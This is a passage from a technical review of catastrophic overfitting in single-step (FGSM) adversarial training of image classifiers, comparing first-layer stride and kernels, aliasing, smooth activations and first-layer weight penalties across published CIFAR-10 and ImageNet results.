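A larger first stride also reduces computation. A standard ResNet-18 for 32×32 images performs about 555 million multiplications per image. Doubling the first stride saves about a fifth of them if the stride of the next downsampling layer is halved to compensate, and more than half if the stride of the last one is halved instead. Li and colleagues don't specify which layer they changed.

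Four further training runs would help to separate these effects:

- Keep the first convolution at stride 1 and move the downsampling to the layer right after it. The first layer would keep its overlap, while the rest of the network would work at the lower resolution.
- Keep the first stride at 2 and vary the kernel from 2×2 (no overlap) to 5×5 (more overlap than 3×3). The feature maps would stay the same size.
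- Keep the first stride at 1 and reduce only the later stride, to check whether that adjustment has an effect of its own.
- Train the stride-2 network with PGD-10. This would show how much of the 3.8-point gap under AutoAttack comes from the architecture and how much from single-step training.

Each would need several random seeds, since a collapse can depend on chance.

### Kernel size and overlap on ImageNet

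Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, ran an experiment close to the second of these on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used random-start FGSM to train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose first convolution has a 7×7 kernel at stride 2. The next step is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. They varied the kernel size and tried replacing the first layers with non-overlapping patches. The attack in the last column had a budget of 4/255.

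| First convolution | Columns shared by neighbours | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 2 | 1 of 3 | 38.9% | 0.6% |
| 5×5, stride 2 | 3 of 5 | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| 7×7, stride 2 (standard) | 5 of 7 | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 9×9, stride 2 | 7 of 9 | 55.8% | 31.2% |
| 2×2 patches | none | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| 4×4 patches | none | 55.4% | 31.7% |

Of the first four kernels, the 3×3 fared worst and the 9×9 best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overlap caused the collapse. The same 3×3 first layer at stride 2 prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, so its benefit doesn't carry over to every network and dataset.

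Small kernels can't be the whole explanation either, because the network with 2×2 patches did not collapse. One difference is that the patch versions have no max pooling after the first convolution. Other networks in the same study show a similar pattern. ShuffleNet V2, which has a 3×3 kernel at stride 2 and then max pooling, finished with 50.0% clean accuracy and 0.01% under PGD-10. MobileNet V2, EfficientNet-B0 and several RegNets, which have the same kernel and stride but no max pooling, scored between 22% and 40%. However, these networks differ in many other ways, and the usual PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 collapses even though it has no max pooling.

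### First layers in robust networks

Overlap seems to help once training is stable. In a second study, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, gave the ResNet-50 a 4×4 kernel and reduced its stride step by step:

| Stride of the 4×4 kernel | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no overlap) | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 56.7% | 33.2% |

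None of these networks collapsed, and robustness rose with every increase in overlap. The total gain was 1.5 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.15 points across repeated trainings of the standard ResNet-50. A smaller stride also preserves more resolution in the first feature map, so the gain may not come from overlap alone.

Peng and colleagues recommend overlapping kernels and gentle early downsampling. Their preferred design keeps the stride-2 convolution but replaces the max pooling with downsampling in a later layer. It reached 33.1%, compared with 30.6% for the standard network.

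These experiments all used single-step training, because multi-step training on ImageNet is slow. Peng and colleagues then tested their complete design with multi-step training, and the ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.0% to 44.1%. But that design also changed the network's depth, width, activation function and block structure. In the single-step experiments, the new first layers contributed only about one point of a nine-point improvement under PGD-10. The multi-step results therefore don't isolate the effect of the new first layers.

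On CIFAR-10, stride 2 prevents the collapse, but it also reduces overlap and early resolution, and more of both made the ImageNet networks more robust. The highest robustness the stride-2 network can reach might therefore be lower than the original's, even with multi-step training.

### Later tests of vision transformers

Two later studies found that vision transformers also suffer from the collapse, so non-overlapping patches are not enough to prevent it. Lin and colleagues trained a ViT-Small from scratch, while *Blacksmith* (Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the larger ViT-B for 30 epochs. Both used CIFAR-10 and three random seeds. Lin and colleagues attacked their models with PGD-50-10, and *Blacksmith* used 30 steps from three starts.

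| Network | Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 39.3 ± 1.5% | 25.7 ± 0.5% |
| ViT-Small | Plain FGSM | 12/255 | 25.3 ± 0.8% | 17.8 ± 0.5% |
| ViT-Small | Plain FGSM | 16/255 | 14.3 ± 6.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 39.4 ± 15.5% | 9.9 ± 14.1% |
| ViT-B | Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 88.7 ± 0.6% | 43.2 ± 0.9% |
| ViT-B | N-FGSM | 8/255 | 67.9 ± 23.8% | 31.4 ± 22.2% |

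The large margins for ViT-B reflect very different results between runs. A mean of 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14.1 matches two runs at 0% and one at about 30%, and the N-FGSM figures match one run at 0% and two at about 47%. Random-start FGSM, which looks safe in this table, scored 0.0% in all three runs when Salmani and colleagues switched to a cyclic learning rate (one that rises and then falls during training).

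ViT-Small does seem less prone to collapse than a convolutional network, since plain FGSM training of a PreActResNet-18 failed at 8/255 in the same study by Lin and colleagues. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another single-step method, supports this. It reports very little distortion of the loss surface while ViT-Small trained on small datasets. Its alignment measure stayed close to 1 for ViT-Small but could fall to about 0.7 for ResNets.

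However, the ViT-Small that did not collapse at 8/255 classified only 39% of clean images correctly. Transformers usually need a lot of data, and this one learned little from CIFAR-10. It may have avoided the collapse partly because it fitted the training images poorly. Salmani and colleagues found that N-FGSM also worked well on ViT-Small, but they expect their own method's advantage over N-FGSM to grow with larger transformers.

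Fine-tuning is probably not why ViT-B was unstable. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM is much less prone to collapse in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. When only a final linear layer was trained, models did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255.

The first transformer experiment was a useful source of ideas but weak evidence about patches, because it covered one small architecture and transformers differ from convolutional networks in much more than their first layer.

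### Aliasing

Another explanation is aliasing, which can occur when a network shrinks its feature maps. If a layer samples a signal too coarsely, high frequencies reappear as low ones. For example, suppose an attacker brightens every even column of an image by 8/255 and darkens every odd column by the same amount. A layer that keeps only the even columns turns these stripes into a uniform brightening of the whole image. To avoid aliasing, the layer must first remove all frequencies above half the new sampling rate. Ordinary strided convolutions and pooling layers don't guarantee this.

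Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, measured aliasing during FGSM training and found that it increased when the network collapsed. They then built a downsampling layer without aliasing. It works in three steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the feature map, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. Keep the low-frequency half in each direction and discard the rest.
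3. Transform the result back, which gives a feature map of half the width and height.

They compared this with other downsampling methods in a PreActResNet-18 that they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Downsampling | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Blurring first | 86.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Adaptive blurring | 90.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
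| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 12.1% | 5.9% |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | 84.8% | 38.4% | 36.7% |

Only FrequencyLowCut pooling prevented the collapse, and it did so on a wider network too. An epoch with it took 34.5 seconds, compared with 27.3 for standard FGSM training and 115.4 for PGD training. Grabinski and colleagues distinguish their method from the ones that failed by noting that blurring reduces aliasing without eliminating it. The new layer made little difference to robustness in a network trained without adversarial examples, so it can't replace adversarial training.

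*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) independently confirmed that FrequencyLowCut pooling prevented the collapse at 8/255, with 45.9% robust accuracy under a different training protocol. In the same study, removing a few of the highest frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images before training also prevented it, with no change to the network. But the study concludes that the features that cause a collapse do not always come from high frequencies or aliasing.

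Aliasing could explain part of the ImageNet results. A 7×7 or 9×9 kernel has enough weights to learn a reasonably good filter against high frequencies, while a 3×3 kernel can learn only a crude one. The patches don't fit this explanation, because a 2×2 kernel is an even cruder filter, yet the network that used them remained stable.

Aliasing doesn't easily explain why stride 2 helps on CIFAR-10 either. The modified network halves its feature maps three times, like the original, but one of those steps now acts directly on the image, where the finest detail is. The larger stride doesn't force the network to discard this detail, because each position of the 3×3 kernel covers 27 colour values and produces 64 outputs. Even at stride 3, the first layer could preserve every pixel value. Measuring aliasing in the stride-1 and stride-2 networks throughout training would show whether the larger stride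 reduces it anyway, for example because the first layer learns smoother kernels.

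## Smooth activation functions

A convolutional network applies an activation function to every number it passes between its convolutions. PreActResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, max(0, x), whose graph has a sharp corner at zero. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which is smooth. This difference led Li and colleagues to try smooth functions in a convolutional network.

### How the kink turns the gradient

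ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so each unit is either off or on. Take a small network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x + bᵢ, 0)

Its gradient with respect to the image is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. As long as no unit switches, the gradient is constant and the linear approximation behind FGSM is exact. When a change in the image pushes a unit's input across zero, the whole term uᵢwᵢ enters or leaves the sum at once. If many units switch, the gradient can point in a very different direction.

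Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which collapsed around epoch 6 of FGSM training at ε = 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Most of its units were off on a clean image, but random noise within the budget switched nearly half of them on. For a single filter whose units have equal output weights, the cosine between the gradients before and after adding noise is at most √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of active units before and after. If the share of active units rises from 2% to 50%, the cosine cannot exceed 0.2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

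### Softplus and its curvature

Li and colleagues tested four smooth functions. In the formulas, s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1.

- SiLU, also called Swish, is x · s(x).
- GELU is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
- ELU is x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones.
- Parametric Softplus is f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)), where α controls how closely the curve follows ReLU.

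Differentiating Softplus once gives its slope, and differentiating again gives its curvature:

f′(x) = exp(αx) / (1 + exp(αx)) = s(αx)

f″(x) = α · s(αx) · (1 − s(αx))

The product s(1 − s) is largest at x = 0, where s = ½, so the curvature peaks there at α/4. The slope rises from 0 to 1 for every α, so the total area under f″ is always 1. A small α spreads the bend over a wide range of inputs, while ReLU concentrates it at a single point.

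| | ReLU | Softplus, α = 10 | Softplus, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at x = 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Slope at x = −0.05 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Slope at x = 0.05 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Peak curvature | unbounded | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Inputs with slope between 0.1 and 0.9 | none | −0.22 to 0.22 | −1.10 to 1.10 |

Noise that moves a unit's input from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the slope of ReLU from 0 to 1, but changes the slope of Softplus with α = 2 by only 0.05. The last row shows how much the two Softplus curves differ in practice. PreActResNet-18 normalizes its feature maps just before the activation function. If the normalized inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 17% of them fall in the range of intermediate slopes when α = 10, and 73% when α = 2.

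A low α does not strictly limit the network's curvature, because f with α = 2 at input 5x equals five times f with α = 10 at input x. Making the weights before the function five times larger and those after it five times smaller therefore turns an α = 2 network into an α = 10 network. Training can still produce a sharply curved network, but the weights have to grow for that to happen.

### Smooth Adversarial Training

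In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) made the case for smooth activation functions. Adversarial training uses gradients to build the attack and to update the weights, and they argued that ReLU's abrupt change in slope makes both gradients worse.

To test this, they trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a single-step attack from a random start at ε = 4/255. All the networks in the table used ReLU in the forward pass, but some used the slope of Softplus with α = 10 in the backward pass. They measured robust accuracy with a 200-step PGD attack.

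| Where training used the Softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Building the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The better attack gradient made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, as training on harder examples often does. The better weight updates improved both robustness and clean accuracy. Using Softplus for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU reached 42.3%, with 69.7% clean accuracy. A ReLU network three times as deep reached only 39.4%. Adding a second attack step to ReLU training raised robust accuracy by just 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

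Smooth functions also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU gives 0, so Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is 0 there too. This function, SmoothReLU, equals x − (1/α) log(αx + 1) for positive inputs, and it reached 40.3% robustness. They also put a kink in ELU by multiplying its negative part by a constant. Robustness fell steadily as the constant rose from 1 to 2, by 7.9 points in all. A variant that changes shape in a similar way but keeps its slope continuous lost only 0.5 points. These two experiments are good evidence that the continuous slope itself helped in this setting.

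The ImageNet gains do not directly concern catastrophic overfitting, because they improved training that already worked. The ReLU baseline had not collapsed, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 was stable at this budget, with 30.6% robust accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained their largest SiLU network for longer, they added early stopping to guard against catastrophic overfitting rather than relying on the smooth function.

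Their results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. With single-step training of a ResNet-18 at 8/255, GELU and Softplus improved AutoAttack accuracy over ReLU by 0.7 and 2.3 points respectively, but SiLU and ELU made it significantly worse. SiLU and ELU also had higher training errors than ReLU, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

Singla et al. (2021) argued in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that an activation function's curvature matters more than its smoothness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs, long enough for robust overfitting to develop. The table adds peak curvatures calculated from the functions' formulas. LiSHT is x · tanh(x), and Mish closely resembles SiLU.

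| Activation | Peak curvature | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust test accuracy, final | Robust test accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.6 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Among the smooth functions, those with lower curvature had a smaller gap between results on training and test images, and declined less from the best checkpoint to the last. The decline was 3.1 points for LiSHT and 0.5 for SiLU. But a ReLU network stopped at its best checkpoint was still the most robust. The benefit of SiLU was clearer on CIFAR-100, where it finished at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, although their best checkpoints were almost equal.

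LeakyReLU reduced robust overfitting even though it isn't smooth. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and a smaller value k for negative ones, so the slope jumps by 1 − k at zero. With k = 0.5, the gap between training and test robustness was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ReLU. LiSHT is smooth but sharply curved, and its gap was larger than ReLU's. The size of the change in slope seems to matter more for robust overfitting than whether the change is abrupt.

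Singla and colleagues explain the role of curvature with a two-layer network, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image is

H = W₁ᵀ · diag( σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The matrix contains σ″ directly, and in their trained networks its largest eigenvalue was indeed higher for activation functions with more curvature. The same kind of matrix determines the error that FGSM makes by treating the loss as linear. With the weights fixed, reducing α from 10 to 2 cuts the maximum of σ″ to a fifth, and the upper limit on the network's contribution to this error falls in proportion. This gives a reason to expect low curvature to help against catastrophic overfitting too, although Singla and colleagues trained only with a multi-step attack.

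### Smaller gains in multi-step training

Other multi-step experiments on CIFAR-10 found much smaller gains than the nine points on ImageNet. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported the best results with SiLU, which improved robust accuracy by about one point. Other smooth functions were not reliably better than ReLU, and the paper concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

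*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used the 110-epoch schedule that Li and colleagues later adopted. With the setting that Xie and colleagues recommended, Softplus reached 54.3% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 53.6% for ReLU and 52.2% for GELU. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher than ReLU's, at 82.8% against 82.5%.

*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain. It presents a new activation function, (1/α) log(1 + exp(−αx)) + x, with inputs clipped to a fixed range. Since x equals (1/α) log(exp(αx)), the formula is parametric Softplus. With PGD training of a ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 52.0% when α = 36, compared with 49.8% for ReLU. But this is the highest of several single runs with different values of α, so chance probably inflates the gain over ReLU, and the clipping may account for some of it. At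 α = 36, the function's peak curvature is 9, eighteen times that of the curve Li and colleagues chose for FGSM training.

Smooth functions may help more when the training attack is weak. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient as units switch on or off, so it depends less on any one gradient. The dataset must matter too, because Xie and colleagues also used a single-step attack on CIFAR-10 and gained at most 2.3 points.

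### The test against catastrophic overfitting

Li and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255, changing only the activation function. All four smooth functions either prevented catastrophic overfitting or greatly reduced it. Robust accuracy was steadier with ELU than with GELU, and steadier with Softplus when α was smaller. The Softplus comparison is more informative because it changes only one parameter and keeps the general shape of the curve.

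The difference between ELU and GELU has been attributed to ELU being smoother, but which of the two is smoother depends on the measure. ELU's curvature approaches 1 just below x = 0, above GELU's peak of 0.8. But ELU bends only on the negative side, so its slope changes by 0.10 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, compared with 0.16 for GELU. Peak curvature alone therefore doesn't predict how steady training will be.

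Softplus with α = 2 performed best, and Li and colleagues named this version FGSM-Smooth:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-Smooth | 74.9% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| PGD-10 with ReLU | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

Its robustness is close to that of the stride-2 network, but its clean accuracy is 8.2 points lower.

Independent evidence on single-step training is limited and mixed. Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment supports Softplus, but it measured final robustness, not whether a smooth function prevents a collapse that would otherwise occur. Vision transformers normally use GELU, yet the ViT-B networks that Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned with plain FGSM mostly lost their robustness. GELU was evidently not enough to protect these networks, although transformers also differ from convolutional networks in many other ways.

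LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 would be a useful further test because it keeps ReLU's kink but halves the jump in slope. If plain FGSM training stayed stable with it, the size of the jump would matter more than smoothness, as it does in robust overfitting.

### The loss of clean accuracy

FGSM-Smooth misclassifies 25.1% of clean images and the PGD-10 reference 17.4%, so FGSM-Smooth makes 44% more errors. These extra errors account for most of its lower robust accuracy, because both models keep about the same share of their clean accuracy under attack. That share is 63% for both under PGD-50-10, and under AutoAttack it is 57% for FGSM-Smooth and 58% for the reference.

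Very low curvature can cause this kind of loss even with multi-step training. Singla and colleagues varied the sharpness of SiLU with a parameter β, using x · s(βx), whose curvature peaks at β/2:

| β | Peak curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 73.6% | 45.2% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 80.6% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 83.4% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 84.5% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 83.6% | 50.6% |

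The model with the gentlest activation curve reached only 47.0% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was underfitting. Softplus with α = 2 has the same peak curvature as SiLU, and models with SiLU had 3.2 points lower clean accuracy than those with ReLU in these experiments. If the two functions behave similarly, curvature explains less than half of FGSM-Smooth's 7.7-point loss.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, may explain some of the rest. A Softplus network with α = 2 needs larger weights to produce sharp bends, and weight decay limits their growth. Pang and colleagues found that ELU and three other activation functions performed much worse at the usual strength of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so they used a tenth of that for those four. They did not need to reduce weight decay for Softplus, but they used the much sharper α = 10. Li and colleagues kept the usual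 strength throughout.

Clean accuracy recovered to 82.1% when Li and colleagues combined Softplus at α = 2 with a first stride of 2, so using α = 2 does not always cause the loss in accuracy. They did not report results for PGD-10 training with the same function, which would show how much of the loss comes from the function and how much from the single-step attack.

### Does smoothness only hide weaknesses?

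Many earlier defences looked robust only because they masked gradients, often by adding operations without useful gradients, such as rounding the input to a few levels. Xie and colleagues argue that smooth activation functions instead give the attacker better gradients.

They checked this by attacking two finished ReLU networks with a single step, replacing ReLU's slope with Softplus's only when computing the gradient. This made the attack stronger on both, lowering accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. If ReLU distorts the measurements at all, it probably makes ReLU networks look slightly too robust, which would understate the advantage of smooth ones.

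Their SiLU network on ImageNet also behaved as a robust network should when the attack grew stronger. Its accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so further steps would have changed little. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack succeeded on every image. All of these checks use PGD, so they share its weaknesses.

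AutoAttack is a stricter test of FGSM-Smooth than PGD-50-10 because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. FGSM-Smooth's accuracy was 4.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50-10, close to the 3.7-point difference for the PGD-10 reference. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain much of FGSM-Smooth's robustness.

Masking can occur with any activation function, even a smooth one, because the cross-entropy loss can also cause it when a network is very confident. Pan explains that attacks with few steps can then stall on a nearly flat loss surface, while longer attacks still find the decision boundary.

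## A penalty on the first layer's weights

Li and colleagues' last change adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the first convolution's response to the adversarial perturbation. It leaves the images, the attack and the network unchanged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network provides evidence that a single early filter can cause catastrophic overfitting.

### One filter in a four-filter network

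Andriushchenko and Flammarion built a network with a single convolutional layer to check whether catastrophic overfitting requires a deep model. The layer has 3×3 filters and is followed by a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. The network overfitted in the same way as a ResNet-18, and its loss under PGD rose about tenfold while its loss under FGSM fell.

The network had only four filters, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion could inspect each one. After the collapse, they found that one was an edge detector, a variant of the Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. For the rest of training this filter kept its direction, but its weights and its output weights grew much larger than those of the other three. When they set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This is good evidence that one filter made the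 loss so nonlinear. They did not report PGD accuracy after the removal, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness also returned.

A small example shows why a Laplace filter is so sensitive. Take a 3×3 patch whose three columns have brightness levels of 100, 102 and 104. A smooth filter gives each of the nine pixels a weight of 1/9. A Laplace filter gives the central pixel a weight of 1/2, the four pixels next to it −1/8 each, and the corners 0. The absolute weights add up to 1 in both filters. The perturbation either raises every pixel by 8 levels or alternates +8 and −8 in a chessboard pattern, with +8 at the centre.

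| | Smooth filter | Laplace filter |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean patch | 102 | 0 |
| Change from a uniform +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Change from a chessboard of ±8 | 0.9 | 8 |

Neither filter's output can change by more than 8, but the two outputs start from different values. The uniform change moves the smooth filter's output from 102 to 110, far from zero, where ReLU has its corner. The chessboard moves the Laplace filter's output from 0 to 8, and at the next position, where all the signs are reversed, from 0 to −8. If the Laplace filter also has a bias of −2, all its units are off on the clean patch, and the chessboard switches half of them on. Random noise matches the filter less closely, but in the trained network it also switched on enough units to change the gradient's direction.

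A randomly initialized network does not have this problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a lower limit on gradient alignment for a one-layer network with random weights, as the number of filters and image patches grows:

alignment ≥ max{ 1 − √2 · √( E[ exp( −(ŵ·z)² / ε² ) ] ), 0.5 }

Here z is an image patch and ŵ is a filter scaled to length 1. If the filter's response to the patch is usually much larger than ε, the exponential is close to 0 and the alignment is close to 1. The alignment cannot fall below 0.5 at any budget, so the value of 0.08 after the collapse must come from what the network learned in training.

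Since no single filter stood out in deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned to a penalty that acts on the network as a whole.

### GradAlign and the gradient-norm penalty

GradAlign adds the shortfall in gradient alignment to the training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

As before, η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and λ when they are perpendicular. At ε = 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion set λ to 0.2.

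GradAlign depends only on the direction of the gradients. It doesn't penalize a steep loss if the slope is constant, because FGSM solves the inner maximization problem exactly in that case. Low curvature is therefore not enough to make a network robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign while training on clean images, robustness did not improve significantly. When they combined GradAlign with FGSM training, it prevented catastrophic overfitting even in runs of 200 epochs.

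A gradient-norm penalty limits the size of the gradient instead. Li and colleagues tried one, called GradNorm, after seeing the L2 norm of the input gradient jump about sixfold at epoch 11, when their plain FGSM run collapsed. GradNorm adds β‖∇ₓL‖₂ to the loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already compared a similar penalty, the squared norm, with GradAlign. They also tested CURE, which penalizes the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM example. These are their results at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs:

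| Penalty added to FGSM training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 77.5 ± 0.1% | 46.7 ± 1.3% |
| CURE | 80.2 ± 0.3% | 47.3 ± 0.2% |
| GradAlign | 81.0 ± 0.4% | 47.6 ± 0.2% |

All three prevented catastrophic overfitting and produced similar robustness. The gradient-norm penalty reduced clean accuracy the most, and its results varied most between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its being unaffected by the size of the gradient.

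These penalties require a lot of computation because they contain gradients with respect to the image. To update the weights, the trainer must differentiate those gradients with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating through an earlier backpropagation (double backpropagation). Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that later work would find a penalty with the same stabilizing effect but without this extra computation.

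### Deriving the first-layer penalty

Li and colleagues began with a general idea: the network should produce similar intermediate features for an image and its adversarial example. If f is the part of the network up to some layer, the penalty is

λ · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖₁

where the L1 norm adds up absolute differences and λ sets the strength. Applied to the final outputs, this gives a penalty of the kind used in adversarial logit pairing, a method from 2018. Li and colleagues applied it to the first convolution, with weights ω₁. A convolution is linear, so the image cancels out:

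ω₁(x + δ) − ω₁x = ω₁δ

The full training loss is then

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ‖ω₁δ‖₁

The perturbation δ also depends on the network's weights, because FGSM computes it from a gradient. Li and colleagues avoid double backpropagation by treating δ as a constant in the penalty. This loses almost nothing, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. A tiny change in the weights changes almost none of the signs, so the derivative of δ with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

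The penalty requires one extra convolution of δ with the first layer's 1,728 weights. At stride 1 this takes about 1.8 million multiplications per image, or 0.3% of the 555 million in a standard ResNet-18. Li and colleagues call the method WeightNorm, but it is unrelated to weight normalization, which reparameterizes a network.

In the example above, the penalty on the chessboard perturbation is 8 per position for the Laplace filter and 0.9 for the smooth filter. On the uniform perturbation, it is 0 for the Laplace filter and 8 for the smooth filter. The penalty therefore shrinks whichever filters respond to the perturbations FGSM is currently producing, rather than targeting edge detectors or large weights as such.

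Those perturbations tend to match the filters that most affect the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the input gradient is ω₁ᵀg, a sum of copies of the filters weighted by g. If a Laplace filter dominates this sum, the gradient's sign often alternates between neighbouring pixels, and the filter receives a large penalty.

The same relation connects the first-layer penalty to the gradient-norm penalty. In the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Calculating the same rise from the first layer's outputs gives

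ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ = g · (ω₁δ) ≤ max|gᵢ| · ‖ω₁δ‖₁

For a given g, reducing ‖ω₁δ‖₁ lowers the upper limit on the size of the input gradient without double backpropagation. But the penalty doesn't limit g, so later layers can compensate by amplifying the first layer's outputs. PreActResNet-18 makes this easy because it normalizes those outputs in its first block. If all the filter weights were halved, normalization would restore much of the outputs' original scale. The penalty therefore probably has to change the patterns in the filters as well as the size of their weights to make the network less sensitive. Comparing the first layer's response to δ with its response to the clean image during training would test this.

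### Accuracy and training time

Li and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with each penalty in their standard set-up:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with first-layer penalty | 81.7% | 46.9% | 42.8% | 42 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.6% | 44.0% | 56 |
| FGSM with gradient-norm penalty | 82.3% | 45.9% | 42.7% | 109 |
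| PGD-10 | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% | not reported |

Plain FGSM took 40 seconds per epoch and collapsed. The first-layer penalty prevented the collapse and made each epoch 5% longer. It worked at every strength tested between λ = 6 and λ = 12. The paper's formula doesn't specify whether the code sums or averages the differences over the feature map, so another implementation may need a different range of λ.

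The 0.7-point gap to GradAlign under PGD-50-10 could be chance. The 1.2-point gap under AutoAttack is less likely to be, because GradAlign did as well or slightly better in other studies, with AutoAttack accuracy of 44.5% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments and 44.8% in those of Lin and colleagues. The first-layer penalty beats Li and colleagues' random-start FGSM by 1.8 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower. Its AutoAttack accuracy is also 1.4 points below that of FGSM-Mask and 1.6 points below that of the stride-2 network. It is almost exactly as robust as FGSM-Smooth and has much better clean accuracy.

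Li and colleagues found that GradAlign takes 1.4 times as long as plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a slowdown of about three times on an NVIDIA V100, and Lin and colleagues measured 3.3 times on an RTX 4090 (36.1 seconds against 11.0).

None of these papers explains the difference, but counting passes points to a possible reason. Plain FGSM needs two forward and two backward passes per batch. The gradient at the noisy image adds one of each, which would make training 1.5 times as long, and double backpropagation would add more. Li and colleagues' factor of 1.4 is too small to include double backpropagation. Their gradient-norm penalty, which needs double backpropagation but no gradient at a second point, took 2.7 times as long as plain FGSM. Their version of GradAlign may therefore have skipped part of the second-order computation. If a full version takes three times as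 long as plain FGSM, the first-layer penalty saves about two thirds of GradAlign's training time, rather than the quarter calculated from their own figures.

### Large weights in the early layers

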